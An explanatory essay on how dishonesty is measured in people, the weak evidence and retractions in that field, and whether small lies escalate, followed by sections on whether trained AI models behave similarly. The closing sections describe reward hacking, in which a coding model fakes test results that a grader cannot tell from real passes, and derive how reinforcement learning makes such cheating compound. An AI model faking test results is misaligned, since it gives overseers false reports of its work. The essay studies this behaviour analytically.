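# Escalation and Contagion of Dishonesty in People, and Whether Trained AI Models Behave the Same Way

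## How dishonesty is measured in people, and how training changes a model

Psychologists and behavioural economists study dishonesty by giving people a chance to lie for money and measuring how many lie and by how much. This work has led to several proposals about how one dishonest act affects the next. Small lies may grow into larger ones (escalation). Cheating may spread from person to person (contagion). People who have behaved well may feel free to behave badly afterwards (moral licensing). And people may cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest (self-concept maintenance).

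AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also make false statements and cheat on tasks, and their training can include examples of both. Psychologists have proposed that a person's small lies lead to larger ones. Whether we should expect the same of a model trained on small lies depends partly on whether people really behave this way, which is less certain than popular books on the subject suggest. It also depends on whether training leaves anything in a model that affects it as a past lie affects a person.

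### Inferring lies that nobody sees

In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a six-sided die, reports the number and collects that many dollars. The experimenter never sees the die, and so cannot tell whether someone who reports a six actually rolled one.

Now suppose that 600 people do this. An honest group would report about 100 ones, 100 twos and so on, with an average close to 3.5. Chance would rarely move the number of ones by more than twenty in either direction. If only 50 people report a one, then about half of the people who must have rolled a one have claimed something better:

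rate of liars = 1 − (share who report a one ÷ share who should roll a one) = 1 − (50/600 ÷ 1/6) = 50%

This method lets the experimenter measure lying in a group without identifying who lied. The calculation assumes that nobody who rolled a higher number falsely reports a one. It is also based on the people who rolled a one, the worst result, and who therefore had the most to gain from lying. For that reason, *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) treats the result as an upper limit for the group as a whole. The method also needs a large group. Thirty honest people would report five ones on average, but could easily report only three by chance.

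A second measure captures the size of the lies as well as their frequency. The standardised report is the distance between the average claim and the honest average, as a share of the greatest distance possible:

standardised report = (m − t) ÷ (t_max − t)

Here m is the average claim, t is the average that an honest group would report, and t_max is the highest claim the task allows. (When the average claim falls below the honest one, the divisor becomes t minus the lowest possible claim, and the score is negative.) An average claim of $4.24 on the die gives (4.24 − 3.50) ÷ (6 − 3.50), or about 30%. That figure could come from 30% of people claiming a six whatever they rolled, or from a larger number who each overstated their roll slightly. Coin-flip tasks work the same way, except that a coin has only two outcomes, so people can't overstate a result slightly.

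In the matrix task, results depend on skill rather than luck. Each matrix contains twelve three-digit numbers, such as 4.56, and participants look for the two that add up to 10.00. When time runs out, they count their own successes and pay themselves, perhaps a dollar for each. In one version, the experimenter checks the answers of a control group and compares their total with what the self-graders claim. If the control group solves 5 matrices out of 20 and the self-graders claim 8, the standardised report is (8 − 5) ÷ (20 − 5), or 20%, which means the self-graders claimed a fifth of the matrices they failed to solve. In another version, a hidden code on the worksheet lets the experimenter match each person's real score to their claim. Some false claims in this task are honest mistakes, because people miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair.

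In a sender–receiver game, researchers can observe each lie, and the lie can harm another player. Two options divide a sum of money differently between the two players. Only the sender knows the amounts, but the receiver chooses, after reading a message from the sender about which option will earn the receiver more. If the receiver believes a false message, the sender earns more and the receiver earns less. However, some senders tell the truth in order to mislead, because they expect the receiver to distrust them.

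The dots task lets a researcher track one person's honesty over a session, which can run to a hundred trials or more. In each trial, the participant briefly sees a square divided by a line, with dots on both sides, and says which side has more. Choosing one side pays several times as much as choosing the other, whether or not the answer is correct. The experimenter knows the true count, so can identify every wrong answer that favors the higher-paying side. Comparing these with wrong answers that favor the lower-paying side helps separate dishonesty from perceptual mistakes.

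Gerlach and colleagues pooled the results of the first four tasks (die roll, coin flip, matrix and sender–receiver) in the largest meta-analysis of the subject at the time. It covered 130 articles, with 558 experiments and 44,050 observations. The averages below leave out 50 experiments in which researchers reminded participants of ethical rules or told them what other people had done.

| Task | What the lie consists of | Standardised report | Estimated rate of liars |
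|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver | A false message to another player | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | Claiming the winning side | 31% | about 30% |
| Die roll | Claiming a higher number | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix | Claiming unsolved matrices | 17% | 48% |

About half of the participants lied in three of the four tasks, although nobody could be punished for it. Similar shares of people lied in the dice and matrix tasks, but liars took far more in the dice task. Self-concept maintenance may explain this difference, since a modest exaggeration is easier to square with a good opinion of oneself. Gerlach and colleagues point to simpler causes. Anyone can roll a six, but in 91% of the matrix experiments no participant solved every matrix, so claiming a perfect score would have looked absurd. In 75% of the matrix experiments, participants were also misled into thinking that nobody was tracking their individual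 scores, and some may have suspected that they were being tracked. Across the two tasks, people lied less in experiments that tracked individuals.

That last result makes escalation hard to study. To show that a person's earlier lies cause larger ones, a researcher has to track individuals, and people behave more honestly when they suspect they are being tracked. Gerlach and colleagues included only one-shot experiments in their meta-analysis, so its 44,050 observations are good evidence of how much people lie on a given occasion but can't show how one lie affects the next.

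### How far to trust the findings

The participants in these experiments were a narrow group. Students supplied 63% of the observations, the median age was 24, and most of the experiments took place in the United States, Germany and other rich Western countries. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish striking results and not others, in almost all of their measures. Correcting for this bias considerably lowered the average standardised report for matrix tasks. Data Colada, a blog on research methods by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, raised the more basic objection that results from such different studies cannot be meaningfully compared or combined. The table is therefore safest to use as a rough guide to each task on its own.

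In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) assessed the same 130 articles more harshly. He extracted 286 tests of their main hypotheses from the 99 that reported usable statistics and analyzed them with a method called z-curve. Most statistical tests can be converted to a number, z, which is the distance of the result from zero in units of its expected error. By convention, a result is significant when z passes 1.96 in either direction, which happens about one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Well-designed studies of real effects produce a broad spread of z values, many of them far beyond 1.96. If researchers run many weak studies and publish only the significant ones, the values cluster just past 1.96 and drop off abruptly below it. Z-curve fits a curve to the significant results and uses its shape to estimate the studies' power, meaning the chance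 that each one had of reaching significance.

Bartoš estimated an expected replication rate of 0.38 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.49), meaning that if other researchers repeated the significant studies exactly, about 38% would come out significant again in the same direction. The expected discovery rate, which estimates the share of significant results among all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, was 0.08 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.19). In the published articles, the share was 0.69.

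A rate of 0.08 is close to the 0.05 that chance would produce if none of the hypotheses were true. A standard formula turns it into an upper limit on the share of false alarms among the significant results:

false discovery risk = (1 ÷ 0.082 − 1) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.59

Out of 1,000 such tests, about 82 would reach significance, and as many as 48 of those could be false positives. The interval around this estimate runs from 0.22 to 1.

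Bartoš cautions that the estimates describe a body of work, not any single article, and he has no doubt that many of the studies are sound. All of the articles appeared before 2019, so later reforms in method may have improved matters, and all of them used at least one of the four tasks, so other designs may be more reliable. He also coded every test himself. To test how much bias in his coding could matter, he replaced a random quarter of the tests with simulated results from good studies, and the conclusions barely changed.

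The finding that groups of people over-report die rolls is less affected by these problems, because it compares reports with a known chance distribution and many laboratories have made that comparison. Bartoš's estimates bear on claims that some factor raises or lowers dishonesty, including claims about escalation, contagion and licensing. Attempts to replicate famous results have had mixed success. A study in which recalling the Ten Commandments reduced cheating notably failed to replicate, and research on moral licensing has its own problems with publication bias. Studies with large samples, results far beyond the significance threshold or preregistered hypotheses deserve extra weight in this field.

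### The Gino and Ariely cases

Some research on dishonesty has problems beyond weak statistics. Two of the best-known researchers in the field, Francesca Gino, formerly of Harvard Business School, and Dan Ariely of Duke University, have co-authored papers that journals later retracted over doubts about the data. Both deny fabricating anything.

Gino and Ariely wrote one of those papers together, with Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and Max Bazerman. Published in 2012 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, it reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in September 2021. One of its experiments used records from a car insurer, and Data Colada concluded that those data were fabricated but did not establish who fabricated them. Ariely, who supervised that experiment, told BuzzFeed News that he would never have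 posted the data if he had known they were fraudulent. According to the Wikipedia entry *Dan Ariely*, he said in 2024 that an inquiry by Duke had found the data false but no evidence that he knowingly used fake data. Duke declined to comment, and no other source has corroborated his account. In a public note on the paper, Mazar (2023) reports that several conceptual replications and one direct replication of a laboratory study all failed to find the effect.

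The case against Gino began in July 2021, when the Data Colada team told Harvard Business School that they believed she had manipulated data in several studies. The school investigated and found that she had committed misconduct, as Ethier (2026) recounts in *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*. In 2023, *Psychological Science* retracted two of her papers, one on dishonesty and creativity and one on feelings of inauthenticity (Bartoš cites both notices). Gino sued, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

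On 2 November 2026 a federal judge, Myong Joun, ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, quotes his view that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". She also reports that he stressed the ruling did not determine whether Gino committed misconduct, so the university has made a finding on that question but no court has. Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. She argues, among other things, that Harvard's conclusion about one study relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own expert disputed. At the end of November the court had yet to decide Harvard's counterclaim,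 which accuses her of supplying a falsified dataset in her defence, or its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence.

Ariely's second retracted paper, a 2002 study with Klaus Wertenbroch, was about deadlines and procrastination, not lying. *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, after Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin failed to replicate one of its experiments. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, had examined the data files that Hyndman received from Ariely's email address in 2006. In one group, 18 of the 20 participants had exactly the same three scores as someone else, and the team concluded that the data were "severely tampered with or fabricated". The journal said only that it had lost confidence in the data, whose authenticity and completeness it could not confirm, a distinction also made in Ynetnews' *Influential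 Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026). Wertenbroch found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory could explain them.

Two more of Ariely's papers carry expressions of concern, which are formal warnings short of retraction, as Retraction Watch notes in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. One of them, the 2008 paper by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, matters here because it introduced both the matrix task and the theory of self-concept maintenance. The *Journal of Marketing Research* issued its warning about that paper in 2024 over the replicability of the results. The warning is not a finding of fabrication, and evidence from the matrix task doesn't rest on this paper alone, since dozens of other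 teams have run the task with their own participants. But the theory now needs support from researchers other than the three who proposed it.

### How training changes a model

A language model is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Training adjusts the weights.

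The adjustment starts from a measure of error. When the aim is to imitate a given text, the error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. Calculus then supplies the gradient, a list that shows for each weight how the error would respond to a slight change, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

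new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

Developers first do this with an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often a few thousand. Companies use it to make a model respond like a helpful assistant, and researchers use it to study how dishonest examples change a model. If a model is fine-tuned on 5,000 sales conversations in which the seller slightly overstates the quality of the goods, it gives such overstatements a higher probability. Experiments are needed to find out whether the change is limited to sales talk, because the model uses the same weights for every answer. The model told none of those 5,000 lies itself, since someone else wrote them.

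In reinforcement learning (RL) the model's own outputs are the raw material. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the program changes the weights so as to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest version of the rule is:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(attempt)

Training makes attempts that score above the average more probable and attempts that score below it less probable. This rule has no term for honesty, so if a coding model writes a program that fakes a test result, and the grader cannot distinguish it from a program that really passes, the faked result gets the same reward and becomes more probable in the same way. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

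Context can influence a model's answers without any training. It is the text the model can see while it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of any tools it has used. A model whose context already contains three invented statistics may be more likely to add a fourth than the same model with an empty context. This influence ends with the conversation unless somebody saves the text and supplies it again. A released model's weights normally stay fixed between rounds of training, so a lie to one user does not affect what the model tells a different user the next day. A person, unlike the model, remembers the lie after the conversation ends.

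### What would count as the same mechanism

A person's history of dishonesty is stored mostly in their brain and partly in other people's memories. A model's history can be stored in three places, which work quite differently.

Training makes lasting changes to a model's weights, which affect every later conversation with that model, though no particular weight stores a particular lie. The context holds a readable record of what the model has just written, and that record affects one conversation or task. Many models also share records, such as the files, message boards and code repositories that AI agents (models that act through software tools) read and write, and the text that developers collect to train the next generation. A false statement in a shared record can change the behaviour of a model that has never made one.

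Because the places are separate, an experimenter can remove one trace without changing the others. Clearing the context removes the record of the conversation, and reloading an earlier copy of the weights undoes the training. Agents can be run without the shared file, and developers can filter the data before training the next model on it. If the dishonesty persists after one of these steps, its cause lay somewhere else. An experimenter can also rerun the same model without the first lie, so the model can serve as its own control. Neither is possible with a human participant, so psychologists have to randomly assign people to different conditions and compare the averages.

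Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model and a person share a mechanism. A tired clerk and a calculator with a failing battery may both make more mistakes towards evening, but only the clerk will do better after a night's sleep. Something in a model counts as an analogue of a human mechanism only if there is a stored trace of past acts, a process by which that trace changes later acts, and a prediction from the comparison that could be wrong.

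Suppose the model fine-tuned on 5,000 slight overstatements goes on to tell serious lies. Its weights contain a trace of at least other people's lies, and that trace can affect every new answer because the model uses those weights to produce it. The outcome resembles escalation, but if each lie prepares the way for a slightly larger one, the order of the lies should matter. A researcher could train one copy of the model on lies that grow steadily from trivial to serious, train a second copy on the same lies in random order, and test both on the same new questions. The step-by-step account predicts that the first copy will lie more. If the two copies lie equally often and equally badly, that account is wrong for this model, no matter how dishonest both have become.

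## Whether small lies grow into larger ones in people

The idea that small lies lead to larger ones comes in large part from fraudsters' own accounts. Bernard Madoff's secretary recalled him explaining that it starts with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, you get comfortable with that, and then it snowballs. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) quote the remark at the start of their research commentary, *The slippery slope of dishonesty*. Such stories are poor evidence because they leave out people who padded one expense claim and then stopped. Fraud can also grow without any change in the fraudster, because the incentives may become larger or old lies may need new ones to cover them up (Sharot and Garrett, 2016, *Why being dishonest is a slippery slope*). An experiment on escalation has to exclude both of these causes.

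### Lying about a jar of pennies

Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot published the best-known attempt to test whether small lies grow into larger ones in 2016. Each participant advised a partner on how much money was in a glass jar of pennies. The participant saw a large photograph of the jar for three seconds and knew that every jar held between £15 and £35. The partner, who was working for the experimenters, supposedly saw a smaller picture for one second, read the advice and submitted an estimate for both of them.

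Participants believed their partner thought both players would earn the most when the estimates were most accurate. But before each block of 60 trials, the experimenters privately told the participant how the payments would really work.

| Block | The participant earns more if the estimate is | The partner earns more if the estimate is | Average overstatement | Trend over 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
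| Baseline | Accurate | Accurate | (honest benchmark) | – |
| Lie helps self, harms partner | Too high | Accurate | £7.11 | Rising |
| Lie helps both | Too high | Too high | £12.84 | Rising |
| Lie helps partner, harms self | Accurate | Too high | −£0.16 | Flat |

The same 30 jars appeared twice in every block, so the team could measure each lie without asking anyone to admit to it:

size of lie = advice about a jar − the same person's average advice about that jar in the baseline block

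Someone who valued a jar at £22 in the baseline block and at £30 when overstating paid had lied by £8. Among the 55 participants analysed, lies grew in both blocks where lying benefited the liar. The evidence was strong for lies that harmed the partner (p = 0.001) and weaker for lies that helped both players (p = 0.03). Engelmann and Fehr describe the increase as small but gradual.

Participants hardly lied when it cost them money, so that block had too few lies to show whether they would escalate. Garrett's team therefore ran a second experiment with 25 other people, in which a lie helped either the participant or the partner without affecting the other. People started at about the same level of dishonesty in both cases, but their lies grew only when they themselves gained. Tiredness, boredom or a drift towards bigger numbers should have affected both kinds of lie. The team also included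 blocks in which understating the amount paid more, and found the same pattern.

The experiment also excluded the growing incentives that Sharot and Garrett mention. Participants never learned how much a trial was worth or what their partner had answered, and they expected payment for only one trial, chosen at random.

### What the brain scans measured

Twenty-five of the 55 did the task in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The team looked at a region that earlier studies had associated with emotion. It consisted mostly of the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain. They expected neural adaptation, a weaker response to the same act after repetition. Since the lies were getting larger, they could not simply check whether the signal fell. They had to find out whether a lie of a given size produced a weaker response late in the block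 than early on, and for this they weighted each lie by its position:

weighted lie = size of lie × trials left (including the present one) ÷ 100

A £5 lie on the first trial scores 5 × 60 ÷ 100 = 3. The same lie on trial 51, with ten trials left, scores 0.5. The team then tested whether this score helped explain the brain signal after controlling separately for the size of the lie and the passage of time. It did for lies that helped the participant at the partner's expense (p = 0.027), but not for lies that cost the participant money. For the self-serving lies, this means that the signal per pound of lying was stronger early in the block.

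A further analysis asked whether a fall in the response came before a larger lie. For each trial t, the team calculated two quantities:

drop in response = signal(t − 1) ÷ lie(t − 1) − signal(t) ÷ lie(t)

growth of the next lie = lie(t + 1) − lie(t)

Suppose a £4 lie comes with a signal of 0.8 and the next lie, of £5, with a signal of 0.5. The signal per pound has dropped from 0.2 to 0.1. If the person then lies by £7, the lie has grown by £2. Larger drops tended to come before larger growth when lying was selfish (p = 0.021), but not when it cost the participant money.

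Both quantities include the lie on trial t, which alone could make them correlate. To check for this, the team repeated the analysis 1,000 times with each person's brain data matched to somebody else's behaviour, and more than 95% of those runs failed to produce the effect. Even so, both brain results come from 25 people and are not far past the significance threshold, and Bartoš's estimates for the field are a reason to be wary of such results.

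Amygdala activity is also only indirect evidence of guilt, because the amygdala responds to many emotional situations, including pleasant ones. Garrett's team presented the idea of a fading emotional reaction as speculation. Engelmann and Fehr consider the findings consistent with a blunted emotional response, such as weaker guilt, but want more direct evidence. They propose tracking bodily arousal while people get used to lying, since it should fall along with the emotion, and asking people whether they notice their standards slipping. They add that emotions probably arise from networks of interacting brain regions, so researchers need to study more than the amygdala. The scans also can't show that the weaker signal caused the larger lies, because nobody altered the signal. Engelmann and Fehr suggest altering it with drugs that make the amygdala less reactive, which should make it easier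 for people to get used to lying.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the scanning study. Later researchers have used other tasks to test whether lying grows, with mixed results.

### From occasional to constant cheating

In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), Reeck and Ariely reported experiments on whether repeated cheating eventually becomes constant. They used the dots task, paying 5 cents for choosing one side and 0.5 cents for the other. A trial poses a dilemma if the lower-paying side has more dots. They defined continuous cheaters as people who chose the higher-paying side on the last 10% of dilemma trials and on every trial in between.

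By this definition, 19 of 36 students (52.8%) became continuous cheaters in the first experiment and 15 of 78 (19.2%) did in the second. The two versions of the task differed in some details, but the samples are so small and the gap so large that neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common the behaviour is.

The definition also counts people who may never have changed. In the second experiment, 40 of the 100 trials posed a dilemma, so the last 10% amounted to four trials. Someone with a constant 80% chance of cheating on each dilemma trial would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of cheating on all of the last four. Someone who cheated from the first trial to the last would also meet the definition, and at least one participant's unbroken run of cheating began on trial 1.

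The first experiment gives better evidence of a real change than the second. Before their unbroken run of cheating began, the continuous cheaters had cheated about 29% of the time, not much more than the other participants (23%). Their runs began at trial 41 on average, so they typically lasted more than half the session. In the second experiment, the continuous cheaters had already been cheating far more than everyone else before their runs began (47% against 18%).

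People also answered faster once they had switched. The average response time fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds on dilemma trials in the first experiment, and from 0.59 to 0.42 seconds across all trials in the second. Reeck and Ariely conclude that participants had stopped deliberating and just gave the profitable answer. That is plausible, because a person who always presses the same key doesn't need to look at the dots. But practice could also have made people faster, since the "after" trials came later.

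A third experiment, with 79 people, tested a way to prevent the switch. Between trials, one group saw how much money they had earned so far, and the other saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Of the people who saw their earnings, 45.0% cheated continuously, compared with 10.3% of those who saw their answer counts. Reeck and Ariely attribute the difference to the answer counts, which made people's own behaviour harder to overlook. But the counts also reminded people that a computer was tracking every answer, which tends to make people more honest. And since every participant saw one display or the other, seeing earnings may have encouraged cheating as much as seeing answer counts discouraged it. The economist Daniel Sgroi has also found that reminding people of their past dishonesty can reduce later dishonesty but increases it in competitive tasks.

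The continuous cheaters in this experiment knew they were cheating. They rated their own answers as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs. Their estimates of how often the higher-paying side had more dots were about the same as everyone else's, so they had not come to believe their answers.

Continuous cheating also disappeared when the payment rule changed. After the paid round of the second experiment, participants could choose to do another 100 trials that paid 2.5 cents for either answer. Five of the 15 continuous cheaters accepted, and the people who chose equal pay no longer favoured one side. They had chosen to be honest, so the result may not apply to the others. Reeck and Ariely found a similar reversal when they reanalysed Garrett's 25 scanned participants, who each completed several blocks with different incentives. By their definition, 52% of these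 participants cheated continuously when lying helped them and harmed the partner, 72% when it helped both and 8% when it cost them money.

Ariely is an author of both papers, and his history makes confirmation by researchers with no connection to him especially desirable. The data from the three new experiments are public, however, and in the jar study Garrett collected the data and analysed them with Sharot.

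### Gradual and sudden temptation

David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian argued in 2015 that people find small misdeeds easy to justify, so wrongdoing that develops gradually encourages moral disengagement, the reasoning by which people stop applying their moral standards to an act. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarises their four experiments. In the first, the reward for cheating rose over several rounds, in small steps for one group and in a sudden jump for another. The last round's reward was the same for both groups, but the group with the gradual increase cheated more.

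Belot and van de Ven (2019) note in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* that people in that experiment who were suddenly offered the high reward cheated no less than people who had been offered it all along. More chances to cheat for a large reward therefore made no visible difference, and the extra cheating appeared only when temptation grew in steps.

Welsh's third experiment used 50 rounds of the dots task. One group had more and more opportunities to cheat, while the other had them only in the last five rounds. When Reeck and Ariely reanalysed the data, they classed 26.1% of the gradual group and 6.5% of the sudden group as continuous cheaters. Those percentages represent only about twelve people and three people in a sample of 92, but Reeck and Ariely found the same pattern in Welsh's fourth experiment, which had 207 participants.

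Because Welsh's team assigned people to the groups, this is the best evidence so far that a person's history in the task affects how much they cheat later. It doesn't show which part of that history matters. By the last five rounds, the gradual group had told more lies, but they had also had more time to notice that wrong answers paid and went unpunished. Just before the end, Welsh's team asked participants about excuses for cheating, and the gradual group accepted more of them. But everyone whom Reeck and Ariely classed as a continuous cheater had started their unbroken run before answering those questions, so the excuses may have come after the cheating.

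Research on bribery points in the opposite direction. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it at once than when they had begun with a minor form. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students played the heads of construction companies, each bidding against a rival for a contract. Some could invite the public official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them the advantage in every later round. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday to secure the rest. Both routes cost the same in total. The result held when players earned real money and when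 real participants filled all the roles.

The players rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery. Nils Köbis suggests that people prefer one large wrong to several smaller ones when decisions follow each other quickly. The gradual route in his game required two separate decisions to bribe, and a player could stop after the banquet. In Welsh's experiments, everyone faced the final temptation, whatever they had done before. Both results can therefore be right. People who have got used to small temptations may give in more readily to a large one, and people may choose corruption less often when it takes two decisions instead of one. But the bribery studies show that people can commit serious dishonesty without first committing smaller acts.

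### Experiments in which lying did not grow

If repeated lying generally makes people lie more, the effect should appear in ordinary tasks with many rounds. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had participants roll a die in a cup and report the result while remembering strings of letters. The study mainly tested whether a demanding memory task reduces lying, but it also checked how reports changed over time.

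In the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, 40 people made 90 reports each. The average was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second. As standardised reports, these are about 13% and 8% of the greatest possible overstatement. The decline narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Reis and colleagues had promised to pay for every round, while Garrett's team, which reported growth in lying, had promised to pay for only one. Reis and colleagues suspected that this explained the different results, so they tried both payment rules in a second experiment with 46 people. Reports rose slightly from the first block to the second under both rules, but lying did not change significantly under either. A third experiment, with 66 people, also found no significant trend.

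These are weak tests of escalation. Die rolls are a noisy measure, the participants did not lie much, and Reis and colleagues acknowledge that the memory task may have suppressed lying over time because letter strings from earlier rounds interfered with memory for new ones. However, their results are consistent with a review by Abeler and colleagues, cited by Belot and van de Ven, of 90 studies that used die rolls, coin flips and similar tasks. In that review, the experiments with repeated decisions showed no clear trend towards more or less truthfulness.

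Belot and van de Ven also ran a sender–receiver game, in which sellers knew whether a product was good or bad and earned more if the buyer guessed that it was good. In their second experiment, one group had the same low incentive to lie throughout, and lied less in the second half than in the first. As in the jar task, the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round and gave no feedback between rounds, so those conditions are evidently not enough to make lying grow.

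The payment rule still mattered in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which 76 students played 20 rounds of a computerised dice game. The students wrote down their first throw in each round and believed that the program had not stored it, but it had, so the researchers could identify every lie. Lying increased over the session when one random round determined the pay, but it rose at first and then fell when the students earned the total of all rounds.

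The shapes of these two curves are less certain than they look because Wu and colleagues required the fitted curves to start from zero lies at round zero, so even a constant rate of lying would appear to rise at first. But an analysis that did not depend on the curves also found that the trend differed between the two payment rules.

In two further experiments, Wu and colleagues paid everyone for all 20 rounds and varied how satisfied people were with their pay. In the first, with 130 students, half received an extra basic fee. A straight line fitted to the results rises from about 11% lying in the first round to 22% in the last for students without the fee, and falls from about 9% to 6% for students with it. The difference between these trends was not reliable on one of the statistical tests, but the corresponding difference in the second experiment, with 128 new students, was reliable on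 the same test.

Both groups had the same number of chances to lie, so repetition alone can't explain the increase. Resentment about pay may have contributed. Reeck and Ariely found something similar in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. Before each of four rounds of the dots task, a rigged slot machine made people win or lose $2.50. Continuous cheating rose from 38% to 66% among the losers, but only from 19% to 26% among the winners. By the last round, the losers had cheated more often, but they had also lost more money.

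Dishonesty can also increase at the end of a task. Effron, Bryan and Murnighan found that people cheated more when they thought they had their last chance to do so, apparently because they expected to regret missing it. A jump in the final round can make the trend line slope upwards even if lying was steady until then.

### Four explanations of a rising curve

If lying increases over a session for reasons other than pay, grievances or its approaching end, at least four different changes in the person could explain the increase.

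| Explanation | What repetition changes | What would count as good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fading guilt | Lying feels less unpleasant | Emotional arousal falls before the lies grow |
| Learning that one is not caught | Lying seems less risky | Lying stays level if people know from the start that nobody can check |
| Habit | Lying becomes automatic | Lying continues after the incentive shrinks |
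| Change of rule | The person stops deciding case by case and adopts a policy, such as "always choose the side that pays more" | Each person's record shows a jump, followed by faster answers |

Belot and van de Ven's game provides the clearest test of habit. In their first experiment, the gain from a successful lie fell halfway through from €30 to €6, and the share of sellers with a bad product who lied about it fell from 87% to 27%. The drop was immediate, with no sign of a habit wearing off. In the second experiment, sellers whose incentive had fallen lied 37% of the time in the second half, compared with 49% for sellers who had never had the larger incentive. The difference was not statistically significant, but if eight rounds of lying for high stakes had formed a habit or dulled sellers' guilt, the first group should have lied more. Belot and van de Ven point out that habits take time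 to form, so longer exposure might give a different result.

A habit would fit the faster answers in the dots task, but it does not fit the reversal under equal pay well, because people pressing one key automatically should have taken a while to stop. A change of rule accounts for both findings. A person who has decided to choose whichever side pays more can answer without counting dots, and has no reason to keep favoring one side when both pay the same.

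A group's average lie can also rise smoothly when each person changes rule suddenly. Suppose ten people each go from honest advice to a £10 overstatement in a single step, one on trial 5, another on trial 10 and so on up to trial 50. The group's average lie rises by £1 every five trials, as it would if everyone's lies grew gradually. A line fitted to each person's record would slope upwards too. The continuous cheaters in Reeck and Ariely's first experiment began their unbroken runs anywhere from trial 3 to trial 89, so an average across them would hide any sudden changes. To tell gradual change from sudden change, researchers need to examine the individual records, and in the jar task they would also need to allow for the error in people's guesses.

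It is harder to rule out that people lie more because they learn they won't be caught. Garrett's participants received no feedback, but after thirty lies without a complaint, they may well have felt safer. That might also explain why only selfish lies grew, because people have less to fear from exposure when their lies benefit someone else. When people roll a real die in a cup, nobody can check the result, so they have little to learn about the risk of being caught. This fits the finding by Reis and colleagues that lying stayed level. But lying grew under one payment rule in Wu's dice game, where participants also believed that nobody could see their first throw. Some of them may have doubted this at first and relaxed later.

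The only direct evidence for fading guilt is the drop in the amygdala signal before larger lies, and the behavioural results can all be explained without fading guilt. A change of rule better explains the results of the dots task, but a gradual loss of feeling remains possible in the jar task. Reis and colleagues suggest testing the fading-guilt explanation by measuring skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, while people report die rolls over many rounds. If arousal does not decline as people keep lying, fading guilt can't be why their lies grow.

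## Whether a first rewarded cheat leads to more cheating in a model

When people lie more as a session goes on, fading guilt is one possible cause. Reinforcement learning can produce the same increase in a model that feels no guilt, if the model occasionally cheats and cheating earns more reward than honest work.

### How reward alone makes cheating grow

Suppose a model can handle a coding task either by solving the problem or by faking the test result. It cheats with probability

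p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a single adjustable number that stands in for the model's billions of weights. At θ = 0 the model cheats half of the time, and at θ = −4.6 about 1% of the time. A cheat earns R and an honest attempt earns nothing, so the average reward is Rp.

Call the step size in the reinforcement learning rule η. For a cheat, the gap between the reward and the average is R(1 − p) and the gradient of log p(attempt) is 1 − p, so θ rises by ηR(1 − p)². For an honest attempt, the gap is −Rp and the gradient is −p. Those multiply to a positive number, so θ rises again, by ηRp². Weighting each change by how often it happens gives

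average change in θ = p × ηR(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × ηRp² = ηRp(1 − p)

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The cheating rate therefore grows as

dp/dt = ηRp²(1 − p)²

A first rewarded cheat makes a second more likely. If the model cheats 1% of the time and ηR is 0.1, one cheat raises the rate to about 1.1%. This small increase compounds because a model that cheats more often is rewarded for cheating more often. Solving the equation, with time scaled so that ηR = 1, shows that the growth is uneven.

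| Change in the cheating rate | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 |

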